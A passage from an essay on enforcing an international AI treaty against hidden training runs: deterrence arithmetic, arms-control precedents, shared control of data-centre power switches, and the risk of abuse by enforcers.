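Evidence that anyone can check, like the cheating certificates described earlier, would help with some of these problems. Even a small customer could rely on it, and all the parties could respond on the same day, so nobody would have to go first. If this raised each party's chance of acting from 60 to 90 per cent, the expected sanction in the original example would rise to $180 million.

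The history of arms control suggests that disputed evidence is an obstacle to punishing violations. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which led many allies to distrust American evidence. But Roberts adds that some governments must find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. Public proof would force governments that don't want to act to find another excuse.

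A supplier could also commit itself through a contract that suspends sales as soon as a valid proof appears. Threats and lost profits would then have less influence, since the supplier would have to break its contract to keep selling. But one false alarm could trigger all the penalties at once. An independent review before the clauses take effect would reduce this danger, but it would also allow the reviewers to block punishment.

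These sanctions are much better suited to companies than to secret government programmes, because a military project that owns its chips has no customers, deposit or cloud contract to lose.

### Do states respond like other offenders?

The evidence that certainty deters crime mostly concerns the chance of being caught by the police, and an arrest is unpleasant even before a trial. When one government detects another's violation, no one is arrested, and punishment may never follow.

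If the chance of detection is 90 per cent but detection leads to a serious penalty only 20 per cent of the time, the overall chance of punishment, p, is 18 per cent. Raising detection to 99 per cent increases p only to 19.8 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of a penalty after detection increases it to 36 per cent. Better monitoring alone therefore does little to deter a state that others are reluctant to punish, though it may still help others to stop the run or prepare for its results.

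By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own procedures for dealing with violations. Yet Roberts found few cases in which these procedures had brought a violator back into compliance, except after a change of regime, as in Russia. Iraq and North Korea had both resisted for about a decade after others discovered their weapons programmes. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci did credit sanctions with an important role in North Korea's decision to accept a deal in the 1990s, but that deal didn't last.

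Roberts also found that countries cared mainly about violations near home. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian governments showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. A dangerous AI model could threaten people everywhere, which might make more countries willing to act, but only if they believed the danger was real.

This record probably makes treaties look weaker than they are, because it mostly covers governments that cheated and includes little about those that the rules deterred. It is also far too small for the statistical comparisons used to study burglars. The basic arithmetic of p, f and g applies to states if their leaders weigh losses against gains, but the measured effects of police patrols and prison sentences do not apply to them. Iklé expected sanctions to influence cautious governments more than adventurous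 ones, and adventurous governments are the most likely to start a hidden run.

The findings apply better to companies in countries with working courts. The government there can arrest managers, seize chips and collect fines, so detection has a good chance of leading to punishment. Under an AI agreement, governments might therefore police their own companies and check that other governments do the same.

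### Does certain detection spread power or move it?

A serious objection to any strong AI regime is that an authority able to ruin the largest companies or bomb data centres could abuse that power. Near-certain detection seems to reduce this risk. In the earlier example, raising the chance of catching and stopping a run from 10 to 99 per cent cut the required sanction from $90 billion, which only a major government could impose, to $51 million. Twenty companies and small countries could impose that smaller sum between them, so no single organisation would need enough power to destroy a developer.

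Reliable checks could also weaken the motive for cheating. Part of the gain from a hidden run is protection against rivals who may be running their own. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cheats because it can't trust the other. It reports that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. If each side can see that the other is complying, the gain g falls and a smaller threat is enough to deter cheating.

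But the $51 million figure depends on somebody stopping the run. In a monitored data centre, this takes very little force. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when all the chips are in controlled facilities, an operator can cut the power to each facility from a single switch. That switch is also useful to anyone who wants to disable a competitor or blackmail a country whose hospitals and businesses rely on the data centre. But if a government keeps inspectors away from the switch, stopping the run may still take sabotage or an attack.

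Several parties could share control of the switch. Scher and colleagues mention chips that keep working only while several countries continue to approve them. Suppose five parties hold keys. Each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to stop a real violation and a 5 per cent chance of voting, by mistake or out of self-interest, to stop an honest run. If they vote independently and detection is perfect, the results depend on how many votes a halt requires. The last column gives the extra sanction needed to deter the $10 billion run if the developer loses $50 million when the run is stopped.

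| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of stopping a real violation | Chance of stopping an honest run | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 23% | None |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% | $18 million |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.1% | $565 million |
| All five | 33% | Almost zero | $20.5 billion |

Requiring more votes protects honest developers but lets more violators finish, so the sanction has to be more severe. The treaty draft's council, where two rivals must agree, resembles the bottom row when one of them is the suspect. Requiring two or three votes out of five looks more sensible if the key holders are independent, but five allies of the same superpower might effectively have one vote.

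Whoever runs the checks also gains power, even without a switch. Inspectors learn where the chips are and what they do, and can decide whose records to examine closely. The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but not to other members. Designs that let each side check the evidence with its own computers reduce this advantage, as would publishing the proofs. But a country without its own experts or spies would still depend on others to interpret the findings.

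Near-perfect enforcement could also make bad rules harder to resist. When juries in Becker's account refused to convict, they weakened deterrence, but they also protected people from laws that seemed too harsh. Power meters and automatic contracts leave no room for such discretion. If a government extended the checks from dangerous training to any model that criticised it, developers would have few ways to disobey. Mild penalties help a little, since a company could break an unjust rule openly, pay the fine and argue its case in public, but it would still not have the finished model if the authorities also stopped the training run.

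Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence built without an agreement would probably give far more power to between one and ten people. They also propose transparency, shared control and limits on each authority's powers. Their reply is persuasive if the alternative is an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that an agreement needs powers as broad as those in their draft. An agreement that checked only the largest runs would give officials less power to abuse, though it might also miss more of the danger.

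Splitting control of the switch can't protect anyone from a bad rule that all the key holders support. Another of Ostrom's principles, that most of the people a rule affects should be able to take part in changing it, is more relevant to that problem. The treaty draft lets other members recommend amendments, but the council can ignore their recommendations and adopt its own amendments. If detection is certain, countries and companies can't quietly break a bad rule, so they will need a better way to change it.
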